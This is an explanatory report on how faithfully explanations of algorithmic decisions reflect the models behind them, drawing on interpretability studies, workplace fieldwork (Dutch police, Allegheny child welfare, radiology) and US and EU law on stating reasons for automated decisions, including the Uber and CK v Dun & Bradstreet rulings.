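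Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, compared agreement with human rationales to evidence from inside the model. They used news sentences in which trained annotators had marked the words that made the sentence biased, usually only one or two. The annotators did not see the models. Chen and colleagues trained four classifiers, two from the BERT family and two from the related RoBERTa family. Each was trained once in the ordinary way and once with a method that also rewarded attention to the marked words.

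The researchers measured plausibility by how well attention-based scores ranked the words annotators had chosen above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the internal test, they blanked out the chosen words and then restored the original activations in up to 30 attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between words. If this brought back the difference between the model's outputs for biased and unbiased sentences, those heads formed a compact circuit that could produce it.

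Models with higher agreement with the annotators did not consistently have more recoverable circuits. The smaller RoBERTa model, with ordinary training, had the highest agreement (0.687), but restoring its most important heads recovered almost nothing. Some BERT models had lower agreement but more recoverable circuits. The extra training raised agreement from 0.620 to 0.661 for the larger RoBERTa model but lowered it from 0.621 to 0.535 for the larger BERT model.

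Chen and colleagues compared only eight versions, so they could not rule out a relationship in other models. A model might also rely on the annotators' words but spread the computation across so many heads that no small circuit reproduces it. The internal test began by blanking out the annotators' words, so it could not detect the influence of words the annotators had ignored. The results are a reason not to infer a compact circuit from a plausible explanation, but they don't prove that any particular explanation was false.

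### Comparing explanations without a human standard

Researchers can do without human rationales by using simulatability tests, which measure how well an explanation helps a predictor anticipate a model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* used such a test to compare attributions put into words with reasons that language models generated themselves. No people wrote or judged the explanations. Instead, another language model used them to predict the answer to a second question about the same passage.

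Chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that models generated before answering, helped most, raising the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Reasons that the models gave after answering added only 3 to 4 points. Among the attributions, quoting the most influential sentence added 10 to 17 points, while quoting the most influential word made almost no difference. When a language model rewrote the attributions in more fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points, so an explanation that reads better can be less informative than a plain quotation.

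Most of the benefit of a model's chain of thought carried over to predicting other models' answers. Reasoning from Llama improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by about 18. In one example, the reasoning included the remark that the passage never mentioned an Office of Eastern Medicine. The predictor then correctly expected the model to give no answer when asked when that office was founded. A careful human reader could have made the same remark without knowing anything about the model.

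### People who worked from the model's behaviour

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI studied single neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They gave human contractors and GPT-4 passages showing a neuron's activation at each word, and both wrote a short description of what seemed to activate it.

GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activations on text, without seeing the real ones. The description's score depended on how closely the predicted activations correlated with the real ones. For example, given the description "words about films", GPT-4 would predict a high activation for "cinema" and a low one for "Tuesday", and the description would score well only if the neuron's real activations followed that pattern.

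When tested against the model's behaviour, the human descriptions scored higher on average than GPT-4's, but both scored poorly. GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons, and only a little over 1,000 of its descriptions scored 0.8 or more. Some neurons may have no short description because they respond to several unrelated things.

A good score also did not establish what the neuron did. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) checked whether neurons were active for everything their GPT-4 descriptions covered and for nothing else. They also intervened on the neurons to test whether the model used them to represent the concepts described. Even the descriptions with the highest GPT-4 scores had high error rates, and the interventions had little or none of the expected effect.

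## What reviewers say about scores in working organisations

Researchers running an experiment decide what people see and when to ask them for reasons, whereas a reviewer in a working organisation may have to explain a score to an impatient manager with whatever information is to hand. Researchers who spend time in these organisations can watch how reviewers work out reasons, borrow them or make them up. But they usually study only one or two workplaces, so they can't tell us how often reviewers elsewhere do the same.

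### Explaining a crime map

*Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) describes 31 months of fieldwork with the Dutch police. Waardenburg also reported this fieldwork with Huysman and Sergeeva in *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*. She spent 565 hours observing a department of about 15 "intelligence officers", who had to explain a model's predictions to police managers. She also interviewed 33 people, including the data scientists who built the model.

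The model, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), divided the country into squares 125 metres across and predicted where and when crimes such as burglary were likely. It used logistic regression with 47 predictors. Nineteen described the population of a square, such as the average house price, and 28 described past crime, such as the time since the last burglary. Every week CAS produced new maps, with darker colours for higher probabilities.

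Before CAS, the intelligence officers had looked things up in police databases for their colleagues, a low-status job that required no knowledge of technology or police work. After a trial in five cities, evaluators from the police academy suggested that these officers should explain why CAS predicted particular crimes. The data scientists agreed, but thought the officers would need only the maps and the databases. Dennis, the lead developer (all names are pseudonyms), wanted the officers to look for the causes of high risk so that the police could remove those causes. An officer might explain the burglary risk in an area well without knowing why CAS had coloured that square on the map.

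*Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an earlier paper on the same fieldwork, reports that Dennis also thought explanations should echo what police officers themselves say. The explanations were therefore meant to be plausible to the police from the start, but nobody had arranged for them to be faithful to the model.

At first the intelligence officers were what Waardenburg calls messengers. To compile a weekly list, they selected a time period from a menu 168 times and typed out every prediction that appeared. The list gave the crime, time and neighbourhood, but no reasons. Managers found the lists too long and unspecific to use. They didn't know what was behind the predictions, although one officer assumed they probably did. Dennis proposed adding context. In an area with drug problems, for example, an officer could suggest that addicts were breaking into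 houses with poor locks. Managers could have acted on that explanation, but nothing on the map supported it.

The officers then became interpreters. They first tried to find out the actual reasons for the model's predictions by asking the data scientists for a tool that would show how CAS had produced each one. One officer said that even the top three variables would help. Another, Fred, said that if a prediction came from past crimes, the police could send patrols, but if it came from signs that the residents were wealthy, it would be better to warn them to improve their locks.

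The data scientists listed the variables but didn't say which ones had mattered most for a given prediction. They said this wasn't easy to see from the algorithm, and the mathematics probably went beyond human reasoning. Waardenburg reports that the amount of data and the number of predictions made CAS opaque in practice even to the data scientists.

This is surprising, because logistic regression is one of the simpler kinds of model. It calculates the probability of a crime, p, from

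log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

where each x is a fact about the square and each b is its weight. As with the bank's scorecard, we can compare each fact with its average, this time multiplying the difference by the weight. Suppose that the weight for recent burglaries is 0.4, and that a square has had three when the average is 0.5. The difference of 2.5 adds 1.0 to the total, which makes the odds of another burglary about 2.7 times as high. A program could do this for all 47 facts and list the three largest results.

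Such a list would have helped Fred choose between patrols and better locks. But some of the 47 facts probably overlapped, which would make their separate weights hard to interpret, and a large weight wouldn't show what causes burglary. Waardenburg concludes that the officers faced an impassable boundary between machine learning and human interpretation. With this kind of model, though, the obstacle seems to have been at least partly organisational. The data scientists worked in a different building, met the intelligence officers about twice a year and didn't think they needed to understand the model.

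The officers searched the police records for clues without help from the data scientists. They wondered why CAS so often predicted burglaries in the morning, and noticed that people who had been out all day reported a range of times, such as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. They inferred that CAS counted only the start of the range. This was a reasonable hypothesis based on the data CAS used, but the officers couldn't test it by changing the times and running CAS again. When they suggested a different method, the data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven one. When another officer pointed out that CAS was predicting car burglaries in places where cars weren't allowed, Dennis insisted that it was a parking area.

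The officers had more success in learning that managers wanted as little information as possible. They cut the list from an average of 28 time periods to five, and from 56 locations to two, removing predictions that made no sense to them. They added details to the remaining predictions, such as outdated locks, student housing, a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts, or the names of possible suspects. One officer, Ben, described this as telling managers, "It is like this for these reasons."

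Some of these reasons can't explain the model's predictions. The developers had kept data about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling, so it couldn't have based a burglary prediction on a particular suspect being active. At most, the suspect's earlier crimes had contributed to the figures for the area.

Managers liked the new reports and invited the intelligence officers to their meetings. Burglaries fell by 47% in a year, and the station won a national award for the drop. The managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm, but Waardenburg notes that the drop may have had other causes, such as criminals moving into cybercrime. Even if the reports helped, that would show only that their advice was useful, and they could still have explained CAS incorrectly.

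Eventually the officers became curators and replaced the predictions with their own judgements. They had a tool built in Excel that showed patterns in past crimes without using machine learning. It accounted for the whole range of reported times, and they found its results easier to explain. One officer, Wendy, said they would identify a problem themselves and then check whether CAS supported them. The managers didn't know about the change. The head of intelligence thought they shouldn't be bothered with it, and the officers' presentations shrank to a single slide of advice that gave no source. Wendy said the officers no longer referred to CAS, while a police manager, Harry, still said CAS gave direction to police work.

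By this stage the intelligence officers could explain their advice, because they had worked it out themselves. The managers credited a model with decisions that people had made, so they could not explain the advice. A loan officer who blames a low score on income makes the opposite mistake, giving a human reason for a model's output.

### Guessing what drives a risk score

Staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, can experiment a little with the model they use, whereas the intelligence officers could look at the police data but couldn't experiment with CAS. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Call screeners recommend whether to investigate, and supervisors decide. The county's human services department says screeners always have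 discretion over how to use the score (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. Most knew very little about how the scoring tool worked, although many had used it for years. The county had published detailed documentation online but deliberately told its staff little, for fear they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

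The staff therefore taught themselves about the tool by betting on what a score would be, discussing surprising scores, and sometimes running the tool with and without a particular relative included to see what changed. Kawakami and colleagues compared the staff's resulting beliefs with the published documentation.

| What workers believed | What the documentation showed |
|---|---|
| Earlier reports about a family raise the score | Correct |
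| The score is higher when the alleged victim is younger | Largely correct |
| More people on a report mean a higher score | Correct for parents, alleged perpetrators and victims, but a larger number of children lowers the score |
| Contact with public services raises the score | Partly correct: substance abuse records raise it slightly, records of neurotic disorders lower it slightly, and the tool stopped using welfare records in 2018 |
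| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | Wrong: the tool has used broad types of allegation since 2018 |

Screeners had learned a good deal from experience, but they tended to generalise too far. When a screener adds someone to a report, the tool also takes in that person's history. One screener had seen a score jump to the level for automatic investigation after adding a father who had children with other people known to the agency. Adding the father did raise the score, but this doesn't show that large families get high scores, because the tool had also taken in his history.

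Sometimes a rerun corrected a mistaken belief about the score. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on it, then added allegations of neglect and substance abuse to an existing case and saw the score go up. Other results were baffling. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change to the inputs.

Staff can know what goes into a model without knowing why it gave a particular score. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, workers knew a tool's inputs and what it predicted, but nobody told them why a score was high or low. They seem to have discussed only the score itself in their meetings. The Dutch intelligence officers had also received a list of variables and found that it didn't answer their question.

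In Allegheny County, workers guessed at what had produced a score when deciding whether to follow it. In one case, a screener thought the score was high because the tool had counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. His absence was a good reason to ignore his record, whether or not the record had raised the score. In other cases, screeners dismissed high scores because they thought separated parents repeatedly reporting each other had raised them. This is riskier because it depends on the screener being right about the model. If something else had raised the score, the screener might have overlooked a real danger.

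Workers also had reasons for following the score that had nothing to do with the child. To reject a report that scored 18 or more, a supervisor had to complete an override process and write an explanation. Some workers agreed with high scores to avoid this work, or because they believed managers were watching how often they disagreed. Written reasons for overrides may therefore contain information about those cases, but a worker who gave no reason may simply not have wanted to write one.

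One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. But the researchers watched the same screener switch from rejecting a report to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score, although it wasn't high enough to make an investigation mandatory. "I have to recommend it," the screener said. This fits Ericsson and Simon's view that people report their reasons more reliably while making a decision than when they generalise about their decisions.

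People may also know the real reason for a decision but be unable to give it. Caseworkers, who carry out the investigations, don't see the scores. One supervisor reported sending on some cases only because of pressure to follow a high score. The supervisor said that some caseworkers had complained about having to investigate these cases, and that it was hard to explain the decision to them.

### Checking the patient instead of the tool

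Radiologists can respond to an unexplained result by looking again at the patient's scan. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital, observing more than 1,000 diagnoses with and without AI tools over ten months. When they used AI, the radiologists made their own assessment before opening the AI result, which came with no explanation and usually differed from theirs.

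In the chest department, the tool circled possible lung nodules, small spots that may be cancerous. When it circled something unexpected, radiologists zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring images, adjusted the contrast and compared earlier scans. One radiologist rejected one of three unexpected circles and added the other two to his findings. Another concluded that two circled spots were bone, which can look like a nodule.

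Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation" and say that it helped the radiologists understand the tool's results. But because the radiologists were examining the lung rather than the tool, they could find out whether a spot was a nodule, but not why the tool had circled it. The tool may have mistaken bone for a nodule, as a person might, but nobody tested that.

This may not have mattered for the diagnosis. A radiologist who looks again and finds a nodule has a good medical reason for reporting it and can explain why the report changed. A full explanation would also include the tool's role, since the radiologist might not have looked there again without the circle.

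The breast radiologists rarely did this kind of checking. Each saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case, and they usually dismissed unexpected marks after a brief look. One complained that the tool had marked some calcium deposits but not others that looked identical.

Besides time pressure, having too few images could make it hard for radiologists to work out why an AI tool disagreed with them. In the children's department, they estimated how mature a child's bones were by comparing an X-ray of the hand with a book of standard images, one for each year of age. The tool gave more precise answers, such as 11 years and 8 months. One radiologist thought a boy's bone age was 8 or 9, but the tool put it close to 10. She went back to the X-ray and the book to find out why, but she had only one image of the hand, whereas a chest scan offers many views of the same spot.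 She saw nothing new and kept her own estimate.

She and a colleague also wondered whether the tool was relying on the wrist bones, in which case they might disagree with it. The algorithm's developers could produce saliency maps, but the hospital's version didn't include them. The two could have used a faithful map to check their guess.

Lebovitz and colleagues couldn't establish which department used AI best, because they lacked full information about what later happened to the patients. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back about an area that the tool hadn't marked, and a colleague then judged it benign. The tool may have been right not to mark the area, but only the patient's later health could confirm that.

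The researchers observed these tools in 2019, and AI has improved greatly since. Knowable Magazine now describes it as matching or exceeding radiologists' performance. With a better tool, a radiologist has more reason to accept a mark she can't explain. Her report may be more accurate, while she is less able to explain its basis.

### Two disputes over care

People affected by a decision may hear about it from a reviewer who can neither explain nor check the output. In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Nurses had previously used their own judgement, but now they asked a long series of questions and entered the answers, and the software assigned the hours. The news site The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56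 hours a week to 32.

When people asked the nurses to explain a decision, the nurses could say little more than that the computer had made it. That was true, and better than an invented medical reason, but it gave people nothing to challenge. The nurses could have said which answers they had entered, but not how the software turned those answers into hours.

Bradley Ledgerwood and others sued Arkansas, and closer examination of the algorithm revealed errors. The software did not account for diabetes, and a separate mistake in how it handled cerebral palsy affected hundreds of people. A nurse could have recorded every answer correctly without discovering either problem. In May 2018, a state judge stopped Arkansas from using the system because the state had not given proper public notice before adopting it.

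The Arkansas nurses openly attributed the cuts to the computer, whereas the insurer in the dispute over nH Predict attributes its decisions to doctors. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. In 2023 the health news site STAT described the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, for whom the algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day and said she was ready to go home, where she lived alone. Her medical notes showed that she was in severe pain and couldn't dress or go to the toilet without help.

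A refusal of this kind can involve three statements. The algorithm estimates a length of stay. A reviewer recommends when cover should end. A medical director then gives the official ground, for example that the patient no longer meets the conditions for cover under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. STAT also reported that managers at naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the estimate. If a reviewer chose a date to meet that target, the target helps explain the recommendation, even if the file records a medical reason.

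UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions and bases them on Medicare's criteria. That may accurately describe the medical director's stated reason, even if nH Predict's estimate determined when the director received the file. Patients and their families brought a class action, and in February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but allowed those for breach of contract to continue. The insurer's documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, but the judge did not rule on whether they had.

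One way to find out would be to compare the estimates with the dates cover ended. If payments regularly stopped on the predicted day, even for patients whose notes showed very different rates of recovery, the medical grounds probably would not explain the timing.

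## What courts and regulators accept as the reasons for an automated decision

In the United States, a bank that refused a loan solely because of a credit score could break the law by telling the applicant that their income was too low. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles refused applicants to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. It isn't enough for a lender to say that they fell short of its internal standards or didn't score highly enough.

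BankersOnline's *Part 1002* reproduces the regulation and its official interpretation, a commentary that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains. A lender must give reasons when it takes "adverse action", a term that excludes some refusals, such as when the lender doesn't offer the type of credit requested or the law prohibits it from lending.

### Scores, judgement and mixtures of the two

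Under comment 2 in the official interpretation, a lender's reasons must accurately describe "the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't cite a reason it didn't use, even if that reason would have justified the refusal.

Regulation B puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility when a scoring system produced the refusal. Under comment 4, the lender may give only reasons that the system scored and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. In the commentary's example, that factor is the age of a car, and the lender has to disclose it rather than substitute a reason that sounds more sensible, such as too much debt.

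A lender's letter can comply with comments 1 and 3 and still leave the applicant unable to work out what would have changed the result. Under comment 3, the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, and need not explain why a factor counted against the applicant. Comment 1 sets no number of reasons but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

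Comment 5 describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. It may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to either. As the scorecard example showed, the two comparisons can give different main reasons for the same refusal, so a lender has some choice about which reasons to give, even when every candidate reason is true of the model.

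That choice is probably wider with modern models. The comment assumes a system that gives separate points for each factor, which a neural network doesn't do. A lender can use Shapley values instead, but it then has to decide what counts as a "substantially similar" result, and that standard is uncertain because it relies on two methods that can disagree.

When a person makes the decision (a "judgemental system" in the regulation), comment 6 requires the reasons given to relate to factors in the applicant's record that this person actually reviewed. A colleague who later finds a good reason to refuse in the file can't supply it as the reason for the original refusal unless the person who decided had considered the same factor.

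Many lenders combine a score with a reviewer's judgement. Comment 7 requires them to take the reasons from whichever part of the process the applicant failed.

| What happened | Where the reasons must come from | Could the bank cite low income, if the score doesn't use it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank refused because of the score | Factors that the system scored | No |
| The applicant passed the scoring stage, but a loan officer refused | Factors that the officer reviewed, even if the system had also scored them | Yes, if the officer reviewed income and it was a principal reason |
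| The score was in a "grey band", neither a pass nor a fail, and an officer then refused | Both the score and the officer's review | Yes, along with reasons from the score |

The same principle applies when the officer's assessment comes before the score.

Suppose a bank approves applicants whose estimated risk of default is below 5%, refuses those above 12%, and sends the rest to a loan officer. One applicant's estimated risk is 8%, mainly because of high card balances. The officer decides that the repayments would leave the applicant too little to live on and refuses the loan. The letter has to mention the card balances as well as the affordability problem, because without those balances the bank might have approved the loan without sending it to an officer. The comment repeats that more than four reasons in total are unlikely to be helpful, but it doesn't say how to divide them between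 the score and the officer. A bank could list three from the score and one from the officer, or the reverse.

An officer who can see the score might find nothing wrong with the payslips and bank statements but still refuse the application because the score was near the bottom of the band. Although the officer did review the score, "your score was too low" isn't an acceptable reason. The bank would have to give the factors behind the score, which the officer may not know. If the officer cites income because it was in the file, the letter will look correct to anyone who checks it against the file, even though income wasn't the reason for the refusal.

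This makes comment 6 harder to enforce than comment 4. An examiner can test whether a scoring system used income. If an officer made the decision, the examiner can establish that the payslips were in the file, but not that they led to the refusal. Lenders must keep records of most consumer applications for 25 months, so the examiner could learn much more by comparing many of the officer's decisions to see whether applicants with similar incomes were treated similarly.

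A separate US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that use a credit score to pass on the main factors that a company such as FICO supplies with it. According to comment 9, doing so doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal. A lender that also applied a minimum income would mislead an applicant by sending only those factors.

### The CFPB's advice on complex models

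In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB published two circulars about applying these rules to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with lenders whose algorithms were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. The bureau said these lenders still had to give specific reasons, and that not understanding their own methods was no defense. It acknowledged that some lenders might use post-hoc explanations, but said these only approximate a model. Lenders would have to validate the approximation, which might not be possible for some models.

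Regulation B comes with sample letters that list common reasons, and lenders often tick the closest one. The later circular, CFPB (2023), concluded that lenders using AI could not rely on this list when none of the sample reasons was accurate. One of the circular's examples resembles the loan officer's mistake. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, a letter giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the profession mattered only because it was associated with low pay.

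The bureau has since withdrawn this advice. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The 2023 circular appears to have been withdrawn too, since the law firm WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* includes multiple items on credit refusals by AI or complex models in its account of the withdrawn documents. The withdrawals did not change Regulation B or its official interpretation. A lender still has to give the factors actually scored, and the checklist was never a defence for giving a wrong reason. But lenders no longer have an official view from the bureau on how to check a computed explanation, and they may expect less enforcement.

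### When a reviewer's involvement counts

The first question under European data protection law is whether a person took part in the decision. With some exceptions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. A company can therefore have reason to argue that its reviewers, not its software, made a decision.

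Uber closed the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. In an Amsterdam court, Uber argued that a specialised team had investigated before it closed the accounts. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making* describes the first ruling, in 2021, in which the district court accepted this argument. Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account permanently, and the court considered their review meaningful.

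The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that the team's checks were much more than symbolic, that the reviewers were qualified to reach a different conclusion from the software, or that they had looked for one. The team worked in Kraków, Poland, and WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that it had no personal contact with the drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* treats the decision as guidance on what real human involvement requires.

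A company that relies on human involvement has to produce evidence of it, and a rule that two people must approve each case shows only how many people approved. The court did not find that the reviewers were wrong about any driver, and two employees who look at a screen and agree with a flag may well be right.

The court refused one driver's request for information and largely granted the other drivers' requests, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the judgments. Explanations of the refusal differ. According to one, Uber had interviewed the driver, so the decision wasn't solely automated. According to another, Uber had already told the driver enough about why the software had flagged the driver's account.

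The interview gave the driver a chance to reply to the accusation, which the others never had. If it was decisive, it also removed the driver's right to learn how the software had worked, even though the interview might never have taken place without the flag. The result is awkward because, under this reading of the GDPR, a company must explain its model when its reviewers do too little, but may not have to when they do their job.

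Metikoš finds the court's reading of Article 15 understandable, since the wording is unclear, but thinks a broader reading is possible. The provision mentions automated decision-making and then entitles people to information "at least" in the cases covered by Article 22, which could mean that the right sometimes applies in other cases. The Austrian data protection authority took this view in 2020, when it granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian approach, because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes.

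### What Uber had to explain

The drivers who won were entitled to know the factors Uber had considered and their relative weight "at an aggregated level". The court also required information complete enough for them to understand the reasons for the decision. These requirements may conflict. Aggregated weights might show that cancelled trips usually counted for more than unusual routes, but a driver who had cancelled few trips still wouldn't know what had triggered the flag. The Dutch intelligence officers faced the same problem with their list of 47 variables.

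Metikoš concludes that the court probably meant companies to explain individual decisions. People have a right under the GDPR to contest automated decisions, and they can't do this effectively without knowing the grounds. Some scholars had argued instead that Article 15 required only a general description of a system, which a company could write before making any decisions.

Uber and Ola, two ride companies that drivers had sued, objected that an explanation would expose trade secrets. The court said that trade secrecy didn't justify refusing to give any explanation, because the companies could give partial information and keep the rest confidential.

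Later in 2023 the dispute returned to the district court. Uber had supplied more information about its human review but not about the automated logic, and the judge ruled that this did not comply with the appeal court's order. Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, the drivers' union that helped to bring the case. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) also records that the court ruled against Uber that October.

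The appeal court had already decided that the Kraków team's contribution was not the real basis for closing the accounts. The new description of the team's work, however detailed, therefore did not explain the closures. It described what people did after they saw a flag, but a driver wanted to know why the software had raised it.

### The 2026 fine

After a separate investigation, the Dutch Data Protection Authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber in August 2026, €824,990,000, over accounts Uber had deactivated between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that the Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated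 decisions.

These deactivations differed from those in the Amsterdam judgments. Software temporarily suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The authority therefore did not have to decide whether any reviewer had done enough.

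The two findings about fraud are compatible. Software could have suspended a driver immediately, without human involvement, and the team in Kraków could have considered later whether to make the closure permanent. Those would be two decisions, each with its own explanation. A driver who lost a week's income because of an automatic suspension has grounds to complain about it even if a reviewer then examined the case carefully and restored the account.

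Uber disputes the fine, saying that the authority examined policies the company had ended years ago and that its decisions about drivers now involve human review and a chance to appeal, according to Associated Press' *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026). Uber also denies that permanent deactivations were ever automated, which contradicts one of the authority's central findings, according to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026). Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 no court had given a final ruling.

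The law may change before the appeal ends. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. The proposal makes clear that a company could sometimes fully automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

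According to Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands*, the Dutch authority's current guidance for companies, from July 2025, calls for reviewers who consider all the relevant factors, not only those the algorithm used. An earlier draft, which PPC Land describes, required reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when necessary. As with the fraud accusations in Michigan, a reviewer could meet these conditions without understanding the model.

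### "The procedure and principles actually applied"

The EU's highest court explained what a company must disclose about an automated decision in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, rated CK's finances as too weak. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had neither given CK meaningful information about the logic involved nor adequately explained why it couldn't. When CK tried to have that ruling enforced, a court in Vienna asked the EU court what the company had to provide.

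In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach an automated decision. The explanation must be concise, clear and easy to obtain, and the person should be able to tell from it which of their data the company used and how.

A company can fail this test by giving too much detail. The Court held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that telling someone how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough, but left the national court to decide whether that would be adequate in CK's case. Such an explanation is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

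The word "actually" rules out invented reasons, even sensible ones. If Dun & Bradstreet's system had marked CK down because of her address (the Court didn't say it had), the company could not have told her that the reason was low income, even if it could show that people with low incomes often fail to pay their phone bills.

The duty to explain can also fall on the company that scores a person. CK asked for an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the score, and not from the phone operator, which had refused the contract. The Court had laid the groundwork for this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. The law can therefore treat the score as a decision even though the refusal is a separate event.

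An employee of the phone operator might have been able to tell CK only that the score was too low. Dun & Bradstreet could explain the score, but might not have known whether the operator applied any rules of its own. CK might have had to combine both companies' answers to get a full explanation of the refusal.

The SCHUFA ruling also bears on the awkward result in the Uber case. If a company's reviewers confirm almost every fraud flag, a driver could argue that the flag is itself the decision, and that a brief human review doesn't remove the right to an explanation of it. The argument might fail, because SCHUFA had passed its scores to other companies, while Uber's staff reviewed flags from Uber's own software.

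Dun & Bradstreet had objected that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person can see. This disclosure could do more than settle disputes about secrecy, because a regulator with access to the model, or a court-appointed expert, could run the tests that an applicant can't.

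National courts have begun to apply similar reasoning. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it calculated individual scores. The Dutch data protection authority went into more detail in draft guidelines published in April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), they cover what an explanation should contain, when people should get it and how companies should present it. The draft distinguishes a general explanation of a system from a specific explanation of one person's result, and Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands* (2026) reports that organisations would have to provide two forms of explanation. The consultation on the draft closed in May.

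### Can computed explanations meet this standard?

*CK* did not endorse or rule out any particular software, and legal experts are unsure about the methods available. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) used questionnaires and interviews to study legal scholars' views of computed explanations for a credit decision. The scholars found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views ranged from sceptical to optimistic, and the study could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The scholars were more inclined to think an explanation complied if it would help people exercise their rights.

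This was a small, in-depth study of expert opinion, not a legal ruling. It tested explanations as the software presented them. A lender could put the same information into plainer words, which might overcome some of the objections about clarity but wouldn't correct an inaccurate explanation.

*CK* requires an explanation to be both accurate and intelligible, and each kind of explanation has a different difficulty meeting both requirements. A bank that uses a simple scorecard can meet them by showing an applicant which factors lost points, how many, and what total was needed. This is the procedure the bank applied, and most people can follow it.

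The "actually applied" standard is harder to meet with LIME. Its explanations would fail a strict reading, because they describe a simple substitute for the model the bank used to make the decision. A more generous reading would let a bank use LIME to find a likely reason, test it on the original model, and report only what the test confirmed. "Your card balances lowered your score" may be true of the original model even if the bank discovered it using LIME.

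The Court has tentatively approved counterfactuals, and anyone who can rerun the model can check them. But a counterfactual reveals little about the procedure. For example, a bank could truthfully tell an applicant that they would have passed with card balances of $1,000 instead of $4,000, even though the model also took many points off for a missed payment recorded by mistake. The applicant would start paying down the cards and never learn of the error. Since the Court links the right to an explanation to the right to contest a decision, a good explanation should also include any data that substantially hurt the person's result, so that they can check it for errors.

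A reviewer who didn't run or test the model can describe their own judgement, but the right in *CK* is to an account of how the company processed the person's data by automated means. Górski argues that the law should require a legal justification instead, but a justification would not have provided the account required in *CK*.

### Two newer European rights

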